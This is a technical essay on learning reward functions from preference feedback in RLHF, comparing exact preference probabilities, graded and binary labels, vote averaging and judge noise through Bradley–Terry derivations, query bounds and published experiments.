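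Under the Bradley–Terry model, the inverse of the link function is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), so if the oracle returns 0.993307, the reward difference is 5. A learner with 0/1 labels needs about 15,000 of them to estimate this difference with a standard error of 0.1. The link function is nearly flat at this point, which magnifies any error in an estimated probability, but an exact probability has no error to magnify.

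### Recovering a linear reward

Suppose the reward is linear in d features with unknown weights θ, and let uᵢ be the difference between the features of the two responses in the i-th comparison. Each exact probability pᵢ then gives a linear equation, uᵢᵀθ = σ⁻¹(pᵢ), so d comparisons with linearly independent uᵢ determine θ.

For example, let d = 2 and let the true weights be (2, −1). The learner asks about a pair with u = (1, 1), and the oracle returns 0.7311. It asks about a second pair with u = (0.5, −0.5), and the oracle returns 0.8176. The logits are 1 and 1.5, so

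θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 and 0.5θ₁ − 0.5θ₂ = 1.5,

which gives θ = (2, −1). The learner can now predict every other comparison. For u = (−1, 1), the reward difference is −3 and the preference probability 0.047. If the second pair had had u = (2, 2) instead, its equation would only have repeated the first one.

A third answer tests the model, which predicts 0.881 for u = (1, 0). If the oracle returned 0.85, that one answer would show that the learner has the wrong link or that the reward isn't linear in these features. With 0/1 labels, the learner would need several hundred queries to tell 0.85 from 0.881.

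Computer security researchers use the same equations to copy models. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes attacks on online services that return a confidence value with each prediction. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that, for a logistic regression with d inputs, d + 1 random queries are very likely to be enough to solve for the d weights and the intercept. A Bradley–Terry judge with a linear reward is a logistic regression without an intercept, so d queries are enough.

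Fewer than d comparisons are not enough to determine the weights θ. After d − 1 comparisons, some nonzero vector v is orthogonal to every uᵢ, so θ and θ + v produce identical answers. *Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (2026) applies this argument to a D-dimensional linear class of polynomials. A deterministic algorithm needs exactly D noiseless queries to recover the polynomial, and a randomised one needs between D/2 and D, even if it chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. These counts are for recovering the whole function, but finding one good response can take fewer queries.

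### P2R with a probability oracle

The same change simplifies P2R, the interface that turns comparisons with a reference trajectory τ₀ into numerical rewards. P2R now queries the oracle about a trajectory once instead of m times and converts the returned probability into a reward difference. This difference is exact, so the true reward function has no squared error and P2R never removes it from the candidates. The same argument still limits the number of trajectories P2R sends to the oracle to the eluder dimension d, so P2R makes at most d queries in total.

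| | Sampled-label oracle | Probability oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per trajectory sent to the judge | order d ln(d/δ)/(α²g(ε)²) | 1 |
| Total queries | Õ(d²/(α²g(ε)²)) | at most d |
| Total queries, S states and A actions | Õ(H²S²A²/(α²ε²)) | order SA, up to logarithms |
| Episodes of interaction, S states and A actions | Õ(H³SA/ε²) | Õ(H³SA/ε²) |

Wang and colleagues prove the bounds for sampled labels. The bounds in the right-hand column follow from their proof when m is 1, but are not a published theorem.

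The logarithm in the third row comes from the eluder dimension. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) bounds this dimension for a linear class by a constant times the number of features times a logarithm of 1/ε. With exact answers, the learner can avoid the logarithm by removing every candidate that disagrees with any answer. The remaining candidates then agree about every trajectory whose feature difference is a linear combination of earlier ones, so each new query must add a new direction, and the number of queries can't exceed the number of features. When the judge compares single actions in a problem with S states and A actions, the learner needs at most SA − 1 queries. With 100 state-action pairs, 10 steps, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the sampled-label bound is about 10¹⁰ queries before constants and logarithms, and the exact-answer bound is 99, though the learner still needs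 about 10⁷ episodes.

P-OMLE, which uses one label per trajectory, gains less because its query bound still includes the environment term. It also loses its advantage of avoiding repeated queries, since P2R doesn't need them either when the probabilities are exact.

### Is d the right count?

Research on noise-free learning supports the derivation. Wen and Van Roy (2013) study a learner that observes exact rewards in a deterministic system in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization*. Their algorithm discards value functions that conflict with its observations and acts on the most optimistic of the rest. It chooses suboptimal actions in at most d episodes, where d is the eluder dimension of the class of value functions. *Second Order Bounds for Contextual Bandits with Function Approximation* (2024) bounds regret by the sum of two terms.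 The first grows with the total variance of the noise, and the second is of order d log|𝓕|, where 𝓕 is the class of reward functions. Without noise, only the second term remains.

That second term can't disappear in general. *How Does Variance Shape the Regret in Contextual Bandits?* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem in which a default action always pays ½ and every other action pays 0, except that one action may pay 1 in one context. Each exact observation of a reward rules out only one combination of action and context. A probability oracle does no better, because a preference probability is a function of two rewards and can't reveal more than they do. Under Bradley–Terry, comparing the default with other actions returns 0.62 until the learner happens to try the one combination that returns 0.38.

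The number d can also be very large. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the eluder dimension is exponential even for a single ReLU neuron, one of the simplest components of a neural network, although a different algorithm does better on that class. For a general reward class, Wang and colleagues bound the dimension that P2R needs only by a quantity that grows like 1/ε₀, because P2R must allow for an unknown constant in the reward. So "at most d queries" is a strong guarantee for linear rewards but may be a weak one for a reward model built from a neural network.

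Other classes need far fewer than d queries. Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, take a class of reward functions and add one action whose reward encodes which action is best. Two noise-free queries are then enough, however large the dimension of the original class. They call noise-free learning brittle because it relies on precise function values, and they show that some classes need one query without noise but are unlearnable with Gaussian noise of variance 1. A human judge's preference probabilities are unlikely to encode the best response in their decimals, so this reduction in queries probably has no counterpart in RLHF. Brukhim and colleagues also construct a class in which two queries suffice but no polynomial-time algorithm finds the best action, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal.

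### What exact answers leave unsolved

A learner that knows the reward of every trajectory it has seen still has to find the good ones. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that it can't pick trajectories freely and has to reach them through exploration. Wen and Van Roy give an example with N states in a line, where each episode lasts N steps and gives a reward only if the learner moves right N − 1 times in a row. A learner that moves at random needs 2^(N−1) episodes on average to see any reward, or 524,288 for N = 20. Until then, all its trajectories have the same reward, so a probability oracle returns 0.5 for every pair. The learner can solve this problem with optimism about untried actions, but not with better preference data.

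With a fixed dataset, exact probabilities relax the coverage requirement but don't remove it. The learner needs one comparison along each relevant direction instead of many. In the four-response example of Zhu and colleagues, the only label on the first feature could mislead the learner. An exact oracle would return 0.525 and 0.269 for the two pairs in the dataset. These give weights of 0.1 and −1, so the learner would always pick the best response. Without the one comparison along the first feature, however, any weight on that feature would fit the data.

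An unknown link is a problem even with perfect answers. Wang and colleagues prove this with three outcomes, where s₁ beats s₂ with probability 0.7, s₂ beats s₃ with probability 0.8, and s₁ beats s₃ with probability 0.903. The logistic link explains these numbers with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A second link, which has slope 1 up to a reward difference of 0.3 and slope 0.516 after that, explains them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now let the learner choose between s₂ for certain and a gamble that leads to s₁ with probability 0.61 and to s₃ with probability 0.39. The gamble is worth −0.024 under the first link and 0.005 under the second, so the right choice depends on which link is true. (The paper prints the two probabilities of the gamble the other way round, which makes s₂ the better choice under both links.)

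This example depends on the gamble. If every action led to one certain outcome, the ranking of the outcomes would be enough to choose the best action, and any increasing link gives the same ranking. With KL regularisation, the choice of link matters even without a gamble, because the best regularised policy depends on the size of the reward differences. With η = 1 and a reference policy that picks s₁ and s₂ equally often, the best policy picks s₁ 70% of the time under the first link and 55% under the second.

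### How the inverse link magnifies small errors

No real source of preference probabilities is exact. Rounding to two decimals already causes errors of up to 0.005. Under Bradley–Terry, an error of that size has these effects:

| True reward difference | Preference probability | Slope of the link | Error divided by slope | Recovered difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
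| 2 | 0.8808 | 0.105 | 0.05 | 1.95 to 2.05 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 0.75 | 4.4 to 6.4 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.00034 | 15 | 5.2 to infinity |

Dividing the error in the probability by the link's slope approximates the resulting error in the reward difference, as long as the probability error is small compared with the distance from the probability to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The approximation is already rough at a reward difference of 5. The link is steeper below that point and flatter above it, so overestimating the probability causes a larger error than underestimating it by the same amount. At a difference of 8, the reported probability can reach 1, which makes the estimated difference infinite unless rewards are capped.

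These errors spread to pairs the learner never queried. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) analyses how a prediction for i against j depends on the probabilities for i against k and for k against j. An error in the probability for i against k is multiplied by the slope of the link at the predicted pair divided by its slope at the known pair. In the paper's example, i beats k with probability 0.99 and k beats j with probability 0.02, so this ratio is about 22. If a model learns 0.9801 instead of 0.99, it predicts that i and j are evenly matched. If it learns 0.9999, the paper's formula gives i a 99.5% chance of beating j (the paper prints 0.96).

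A learner can avoid much of this by choosing its pairs well. Suppose two responses differ in reward by 5, and four others lie between them, spaced one unit apart. If the learner compares neighbours, and each probability has an error of at most 0.005, it can estimate each of the five differences to within 0.026 and their sum to within 0.13. A direct comparison with the same error could be off by 1.4. P2R can't do this because it compares every trajectory with the same τ₀, which comes from a random policy and is probably much worse than the trajectories that matter.

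### When the slope bound returns

The proof for P2R requires each recovered reward to be accurate only to within ε₀/(4√d), so the oracle's probability can be off by up to αε₀/(4√d) and the learner still needs only d queries. A smaller α therefore requires a more precise oracle but not more queries. For d = 10, ε₀ = 0.2 and reward differences up to 5, the oracle has to be accurate to about 0.0001. If reward differences reach only 1, an accuracy of 0.003 is enough.

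The effect of larger errors depends on whether they average out. If the oracle makes the same error each time the learner asks about a pair, repeating the query doesn't help, and the recovered reward can be off by as much as the error divided by α. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s, the learner can average about s²d/(α²ε₀²) answers per trajectory, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the query count depends on α again. When s is small enough, this number falls below 1 and a single query is enough. Brukhim and colleagues find the same pattern for rewards with Gaussian noise, where below a certain noise level the learner needs no more queries than it would without noise.

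The factor 1/α² was partly an artefact of the proof for Bradley–Terry labels, but it is real for noise of constant size, because s doesn't shrink for lopsided pairs. An estimate of a reward difference has variance 1/(mσ′) from m labels and s²/σ′² from one noisy probability, so the noisy probability is worth about σ′/s² labels. With s = 0.01, that is 2,500 labels for an evenly matched pair, 66 at a reward difference of 5, and less than one beyond a difference of about 9.2.

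The role of α can also be reduced without exact probabilities. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* uses ordinary sampled labels and proves a regret bound in which κ, the inverse of the smallest slope, multiplies only a lower-order term. The leading term instead contains the slope at the optimal choice, where the link is steep. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) also uses sampled labels. It keeps the Bradley–Terry model and tries to remove the exponential dependence on the reward range by changing how the learner explores.

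## How much do soft or graded labels help?

Real preference data often contain more than one bit per pair but less than the exact probability. Several people may have voted on the same pair, so the learner can average their votes. An annotator may call a response "slightly better" or "significantly better". A reward model may score both responses, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference in scores into a probability. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists averaged votes, reward models and language-model judges as sources of such soft labels.

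Developers often collect graded labels and then discard some or all of the grading. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference scales with five and eight points, and notes that early work on language models reduced the answers to a binary signal before training the reward model. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Meta collected four grades of preference for its Llama 3 models, then merged the top two and dropped the pairs that received either of the other two.

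### Unbiased scales

The only assumption in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* is that a graded label Z matches the preference probability on average:

E[Z | x, a, b] = P(a ≻ b | x).

Suppose the preference probability is 0.8 and annotators can answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The assumption holds if they answer 1 with probability 0.6 and answer 0.5 with probability 0.4. It also holds if they never answer 0.5 and instead answer 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2.

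The paper defends this assumption by appealing to the wisdom of the crowd. It cites a 1907 report by Francis Galton, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Grades such as "slightly better" have no numerical value of their own, so the paper suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer that response. Annotators then have to predict other people's choices, which is harder than saying which response they like themselves.

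The learner fits the reward model with the cross-entropy loss, which for a predicted probability q is

ℓ(Z, q) = −Z log q − (1 − Z) log(1 − q).

With 0/1 labels, this is the usual Bradley–Terry negative log-likelihood. For a fixed prediction, the loss is a constant plus a multiple of Z, so its average over random labels equals its value at the average label, ℓ(P, q). Every unbiased scale, from 0/1 labels to exact probabilities, therefore has the same population loss. With unlimited data they would all give the same reward function, so finer labels can help only when data are limited.

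### A theorem without a rate

A 0/1 label is a finer label with extra noise. In the example with preference probability 0.8, the three-level label is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. Replacing every 0.5 with a fair coin flip gives a 1 with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as for a sampled 0/1 label. This construction is a coupling, which means that it generates both labels together. Averaging the 0/1 label over the coin flip gives the finer label.

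*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* uses the coupling to compare Rademacher complexities. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise, and it bounds the gap between the training loss and the population loss. It is the largest value of (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ ℓ(Zᵢ, h) over models h in the class, averaged over the n data points Zᵢ and their random signs εᵢ = ±1.

The proof has three steps:

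1. For fixed signs and a fixed model, the signed total is affine in the labels.
2. The largest of many affine functions is convex, so the maximum over models is convex in the labels.
3. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function is on average no larger at the finer labels than at the noisier ones.

So finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity. Exact probabilities give the lowest complexity, 0/1 labels the highest, and other unbiased scales fall in between. The number of levels doesn't determine the order, though. For an evenly matched pair, annotators using the scale 0, 0.5, 1 can always answer 0.5, but those using the four-level scale 0, 0.4, 0.6, 1 have to vary their answers to average 0.5.

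The theorem gives no rate for the gain, and the gain can be zero. For example, annotators who use only the two ends of a five-level scale satisfy the assumption but provide no more information than 0/1 labels would.

Standard large-sample theory can fill this gap for a linear reward. If the label for pair i has variance vᵢ, the covariance of the estimated weights is approximately

A⁻¹ (Σᵢ vᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ) A⁻¹, with A = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) uᵢuᵢᵀ.

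A 0/1 label has variance p(1 − p), which reduces the expression to A⁻¹, the inverse of the Fisher information. A graded label with variance v is therefore worth p(1 − p)/v binary ones. In the best case, annotators only ever choose the two levels nearest to the true probability:

| Preference probability | Value of a label on the scale 0, 0.5, 1 | Value of a label on the scale 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 |
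|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 51 binary labels | 86 binary labels |
| 0.60 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.70 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.90 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 5.2 |

These gains are large because the calculation assumes that every annotator nearly knows the population's preference probability. An annotator who reports only a personal opinion supplies much less information.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models the choice of grade differently. In its ordered logit model, the annotator perceives the reward difference plus random noise from a logistic distribution, and picks a grade according to which thresholds the sum falls between. The learner estimates the thresholds along with the rewards.

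In the ordered logit model, grades help most on lopsided pairs. If the thresholds are known and lie at ±1 and ±3, a five-level grade carries about 1.2 times the Fisher information of a 0/1 label on an evenly matched pair, and about 16 times at a reward difference of 5. Even with infinitely many levels, the ratios would be only 1.3 and 50. The best case of the unbiased model has the opposite pattern, with enormous gains when the preference probability is near one half and a factor of about 5 for lopsided pairs. Developers could check which model fits their annotators by looking at evenly matched pairs. Nearly all the answers will be "about the same" if the best case of the unbiased model is right, and they will scatter in both directions if the ordered logit model is right.

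### What happened in an experiment

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* also tests four kinds of label on a dataset of about 77,000 response pairs. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored both responses in each pair, and the logistic function turned the score differences into probabilities. The experimenters trained small reward models either on these probabilities or on random labels drawn from them, with five runs for each combination. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the trained model scored the preferred response higher. The out-of-distribution pairs come from a separate benchmark, RewardBench.

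| Label | Llama-3.2-1B, in-distribution | Llama-3.2-1B, out-of-distribution | Gemma-2-2B, in-distribution | Gemma-2-2B, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Binary | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |

On data like the training data, the type of label changes accuracy by at most about half a percentage point, roughly as much as accuracy varied between runs. On RewardBench, exact probabilities beat binary labels by about 5 points, and most of that gain comes from adding a single middle level. The theorem covers only new data from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't apply to the larger gains on RewardBench.

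The benefit of graded labels also depends on the loss function. The experimenters repeated the Llama runs with a hinge loss, which is also affine in the label, so the theorem still applies. The out-of-distribution gap between exact and binary labels shrank to 2.2 points, and three-level labels beat binary ones by only 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs.

The "oracle" in this experiment is a reward model, so the results show how well a small model can copy a larger one, but not that human grades would help as much. The experimenters also chose how noisy the binary labels were. The Skywork model's raw probabilities clustered near 1, so the experimenters divided its score differences by 20/3, which moved the most common probabilities to between 0.6 and 0.7. At 0.65, a sampled binary label favours the lower-scoring response 35% of the time. Without the division, binary labels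 would have been much less noisy and the gap would probably have been smaller.

Another experiment varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. The paper concludes that some ties help, but the evidence is weak. Out-of-distribution accuracy was highest with 75% ties for Llama, a gain of 0.9 points over no ties, and with 25% ties for Gemma, a gain of 1.7 points. Both gains are smaller than the standard deviation of the Llama runs without ties, which was 1.8 points. When all the training pairs were ties, both models ended up predicting a probability of one half for every pair.

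### How the loss uses a soft label

A soft label serves as an estimate of the preference probability only if the loss treats it as one. Conservative DPO, a version of direct preference optimization for soft labels, does this by using the soft label p̂ as the target in the cross-entropy loss. Each update is proportional to p̂ − ρ, where ρ is the preference probability that the current policy implies, so learning stops when ρ equals p̂.

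*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a different loss,

−log σ((2p̂ − 1) h),

where h is the reward difference that the policy implies. The update is proportional to (2p̂ − 1)(1 − ρ′), with ρ′ = σ((2p̂ − 1)h). A label of 0.5 has no effect, and a label of 0.95 has nearly the effect of a binary one. But for any label above 0.5, the update never reaches zero at a finite h. A label of 0.7 makes the policy learn more slowly than a label of 1, but pushes it towards the same extreme. This loss isn't affine in the label, so the argument that all unbiased scales have the same population loss doesn't apply.

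The table compares several methods for a pair with preference probability 0.7. It assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit this pair independently of other pairs.

| Labels and loss | Learned reward difference | Implied preference probability |
|---|---|---|
| Single votes, DPO | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Exact probability, conservative DPO | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Single votes smoothed to 0.9 and 0.1, conservative DPO | 0.66 | 0.66 |
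| Majority of five votes, DPO | 1.64 | 0.84 |
| Average of three votes, geometric DPO | 2.5 | 0.93 |
| Exact probability, geometric DPO | grows without limit | approaches 1 |

Label smoothing replaces each 1 with 1 − ε and each 0 with ε. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* suggests it to add robustness when only binary labels are available. The results look like soft labels but contain no new information about the pair, and they bias the estimated preference probability towards one half. With ε = 0.1, a true reward difference of 5 would be estimated as about 2.1. Majority voting has the opposite bias because a response with only a modest lead among annotators frequently wins the vote.

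*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* defends its loss by arguing that accurate preference probabilities aren't the goal of training. Its toy example has 100 actions and training data with two peaks, one of them among low-reward actions. Conservative DPO recovers the preference probabilities, but its policy most often picks a low-reward action. The policies trained with DPO and the geometric version shift towards high-reward actions.

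That example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the policies come from the formula π ∝ π_data exp(r), so a learner with the correct rewards gets exactly the best KL-regularised policy for η = 1. If that policy stays too close to the data, a weaker penalty would fix it without distorting the rewards. The paper does report that the geometric loss produced better text in experiments judged by a language model, especially when most labels indicated only moderate confidence. A developer who cares only about the final text might reasonably prefer that loss, but its implied rewards are not estimates of how strongly people prefer one response to another.

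Afsharrad and colleagues describe three methods that use grades in the loss without modeling where the grades come from. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin of up to 3 from the reward difference, depending on the grade. The HelpSteer2 developers multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3, also depending on the grade. Others assigned probabilities by hand, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those probabilities correspond to reward differences of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. If every annotator grades a pair "significantly better", the reward model is trained toward a difference of 2.94, even if the true difference is 5. Afsharrad and colleagues avoid this by learning the thresholds between grades, and report that their model predicts the grade to within one level about 85% of the time.

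Even an exact soft label of 0.5 can mean either that everyone is indifferent or that two equal groups disagree strongly, and Bradley–Terry gives both cases a reward difference of zero. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives each response a mean reward and a variance. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all preference probabilities unchanged. The method therefore adds two coarse quality labels per response, which record whether it clears a low and a high threshold. The paper reports improvements on four datasets with split votes, but the full method benefits from these extra labels as well as from the soft ones.

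### Does a continuous score save a factor of K log K?

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, claim a much larger benefit. They train language models to choose among K = 8 reasoning strategies for each of N = 450 mathematics problems, and a judge model gives each solution a utility between 0 and 1. By their theorem, learning from binary comparisons takes at least order NK² log K + D/ε² comparisons, where D is the VC dimension of the reward class, a measure of its complexity. Learning from utilities takes order NK + D/ε² scores. When the terms with N dominate, the ratio of comparisons to scores is of order K log K, or about 24 for eight strategies.

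The lower bound depends on how the pairs arrive. Eight solutions can be ranked in 8! = 40,320 ways, and a comparison yields at most one bit, so identifying the ranking takes at least 16 comparisons. This argument gives only K log K per problem. The other factor of K comes from assuming that pairs arrive uniformly at random, with repeats, and that the learner must see all 28, which takes about 110 draws on average (the coupon collector's problem).

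The learner doesn't actually need all 28 pairs, because noise-free comparisons are transitive. It does need the seven pairs of neighbours in the ranking, since no other comparison can settle their order. Collecting those seven takes about 73 random draws, which is still of order K² log K. So the bound has the right order for this sampling scheme, although the proof asks for more than it needs. With other schemes the advantage mostly disappears:

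| Task and choice of pairs | Noise-free comparisons for 8 solutions | Ratio to 8 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking, random pairs with repeats | about 73 on average | 9 |
| Full ranking, every pair once | 28 | 3.5 |
| Full ranking, pairs chosen by an optimal sorting method | at most 16 | 2 |
| Best solution only, knockout tournament | 7 | 0.9 |

Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that active selection needs only order K log K comparisons, but argue that developers often collect preferences in batches and can't wait for each answer. A batch can still include every pair once, which removes the logarithm without waiting.

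The theorem also guarantees a policy whose expected utility is within ε of the best, but its proof is based on the number of comparisons needed to rank every solution to every problem. A good policy doesn't require that ranking, since swapping two solutions of almost equal utility barely changes the expected utility. A reward function shared across problems can also generalize from one to another, which reduces the comparisons needed for each.

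In another respect, the theorem may understate the value of scores, because it assumes noise-free comparisons. Elsewhere the paper applies the Bradley–Terry model to the utilities. The best and worst solutions to a problem differ in utility by 0.295 on average, which gives a preference probability of only 0.57. A label sampled at that probability would be close to a coin flip, so one accurate score could replace many such labels.

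The measured gain is modest. With a quarter of the training data, binary DPO had the higher win rate on all three models tested, by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points. The utility-based method led by 1.8 or 1.9 points with half the data and by 2.2 to 2.5 with all of it. With three quarters of the data, the utility-based method came within 0.3 points of binary DPO trained on the full set. It therefore needed roughly a quarter less data for a similar result, far from a factor of 24. It also did worst relative to binary DPO when data were scarce, when better labels should matter most.

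### Many labels on one pair, or one label on many pairs?

Averaging votes requires paying several people to label each pair, and the same money could instead buy labels for new pairs. Available datasets contain few votes per pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses one dataset with four annotators per pair and another with three to five. For a pair with preference probability 0.7, the average of four votes has a standard deviation of 0.23, and all four people agree about a quarter of the time.

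Averaging adds no information to the votes. The log-likelihood of m separate votes is m times the soft-label version for their average ȳ:

Σⱼ [yⱼ log p + (1 − yⱼ) log(1 − p)] = m [ȳ log p + (1 − ȳ) log(1 − p)].

A learner can therefore train on averages without losing anything, provided that it gives each pair a weight equal to its number of votes.

For a linear reward, spreading labels over many pairs is better than repeating them on one, as the Fisher information shows. Repeated labels on one pair, however many, measure the reward weights along a single direction, whereas one label on each of m pairs can cover all d directions. If preferences are equally lopsided on every pair and the feature differences have the same length, the same number of labels gives the same total information either way, but spreading distributes it across the directions the learner has to estimate.

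The advantage fades once there are many more pairs than features. Suppose that the feature differences are random with a standard normal distribution, and that all pairs are close to evenly matched. With n pairs and m labels on each, the variance of each estimated weight is then proportional to 1/(m(n − d − 1)). For 100 features and 1,000 labels:

| Pairs | Labels per pair | Variance relative to one label per pair |
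|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | no finite value |

With 10,000 labels instead, collecting five per pair would increase the variance by only about 4%. A developer with plenty of data can therefore collect several votes per pair with little loss of accuracy, and also get information about disagreement.

Labelling the same pairs repeatedly can be the better choice when new pairs are expensive. Suppose that creating a pair costs as much as labelling it once, and the budget is 10,000 units for 100 features. Nine labels on each of 1,000 pairs then give about 40% lower variance than one label on each of 5,000 pairs. For text, a new pair usually costs much less than a human label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of each annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70, with annotators taking between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. At those prices, and with a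 reward model that has far more than 100 parameters to learn, spreading the labels over more pairs is usually the better default. But the new pairs have to be good. In the same paper, adding 12 million uncurated pairs barely improved the reward model.

Methods that invert the link separately for each pair, such as Zhang and Ying's policy gradient, have to repeat whatever the costs.

Choosing which pairs to label can also yield more information from the same number of labels. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that pairs with a small predicted reward difference were the most useful, which fits the factor p(1 − p) in the Fisher information. However, it used a synthetic judge and assumed that all pairs take equal effort to label, although people may need longer to decide close cases. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), an information-based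 sampling method called Swiss InfoGain did best when labels were scarce, while a ranking method called Borda–Copeland did best when they were almost unlimited.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) recommends putting more work into each comparison when human labels are the bottleneck, by first finding the best of N candidates. It estimates that a tournament can do this with at most log₂ N comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds. A knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, so finding the best of eight candidates requires seven labels instead of three. A fair comparison with simply labelling more pairs would count all seven.

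## Why can a noise-free yes or no tell less than a noisy one?

A deterministic oracle always picks the better response, so its labels are the same whether the rewards differ by 0.1 or 100. An oracle that samples its labels sometimes picks the worse response, and how often it does so shows how far apart the rewards are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rewards differ by 1 if the oracle picks the worse response 27% of the time, and by about 3 if it does so 5% of the time.

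### A certain outcome or a coin flip

For some decisions, the order of the outcomes isn't enough. Suppose that A, B and C are in rising order of reward, and that the learner has to choose between an action that always leads to B and one that leads to A or C with equal probability. Let A be worth 0 and C worth 3, so the coin flip is worth 1.5 on average. Whether it beats B depends on where B lies between them:

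| Reward of B | P(B ≻ A) | P(C ≻ B) | P(C ≻ A) | Deterministic answers | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 | B, C, C | coin flip |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.953 | B, C, C | B |

A learner with noisy labels and a known link function can estimate the probabilities and recover the gaps between the outcomes, but one with a deterministic oracle gets the same three answers in both rows.

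Wang and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove their Lemma 3, which states that the best policy can be indeterminate when the slope of the link has no positive lower bound. Their link is a step function. The three outcomes are worth −1, 0 and 0.5 in one case and −0.5, 0 and 1 in the other, so the coin flip is worth 0.25 less than the middle outcome in the first case and 0.25 more in the second. If the learner takes the coin flip with probability q, it loses an average of 0.25q in the first case and 0.25(1 − q) in the second. So in at least one case it loses an average of 0.125 or more, however many questions it asks. A probability oracle wouldn't help, because a noise-free judge's preference probabilities are all 0 or 1.

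A learner can still get an answer by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these labels, but the answer will depend on which pairs someone happened to collect, not on the judge. The likelihood keeps rising as the reward differences grow, so no finite rewards maximize it. Adding a small penalty on squared rewards makes the estimate finite. If the data contain each of the three pairs equally often, the fitted reward of B is then exactly halfway between those of A and C, whatever the true rewards are. If the data contain more comparisons of B with C than of A with B, the fitted gap between B and C is larger and the coin flip looks better.

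### How much noise is best?

Noise makes it harder to learn which response is better but, up to a point, easier to learn how much better it is. The table assumes a true reward difference of 1 and a judge who picks the better response with probability σ(1/β), where σ is the logistic function and β is a known noise scale.

| Noise scale β | Preference probability | Labels for a 95% chance that the majority is right | Labels to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.01 |
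|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | about 1,100 | about 4 million |
| 2 | 0.62 | about 40 | about 170,000 |
| 0.42 | 0.92 | 3 | about 23,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 1 | about 2.2 million |
| 0.05 | 0.999999998 | 1 | about 12 billion |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | impossible |

The last column comes from the Fisher information per label, σ′(1/β)/β², which peaks at a preference probability of about 0.92. If the judge is noisier than that, random answers obscure the difference. A more reliable judge makes so few mistakes that their rate is hard to estimate. At β = 0.1, for example, it picks the worse response about once in 22,000 queries.

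If β is unknown, the learner can recover the reward differences only up to a common scale, because doubling β and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Knowing the differences up to scale is still enough to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble.

### What the proofs need from the environment

Lemma 2 of Wang and colleagues concerns a noisy judge whose link the learner doesn't know. Its proof is the earlier example, in which two different links explain the preference probabilities 0.7, 0.8 and 0.903 equally well. Like the proof of Lemma 3, it requires random transitions, where one action leads to a gamble over final states. It also requires a judge who compares only single outcomes. If the judge could compare the gamble itself with the certain outcome, one noise-free answer would show which action is better.

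Lemma 2 also requires a gamble with unequal odds. If the gamble is a fair coin flip between s₁ and s₃, the learner can tell that s₂ is the better choice because s₂ beats s₃ more often than s₁ beats s₂. Under any increasing link, this means the drop from s₂ to s₃ is larger than the gain from s₂ to s₁. The two links in the proof imply different choices only if the gamble leads to s₁ with a probability between 0.600 and 0.621. Other increasing links that fit the same three probabilities imply different choices over a much wider range.

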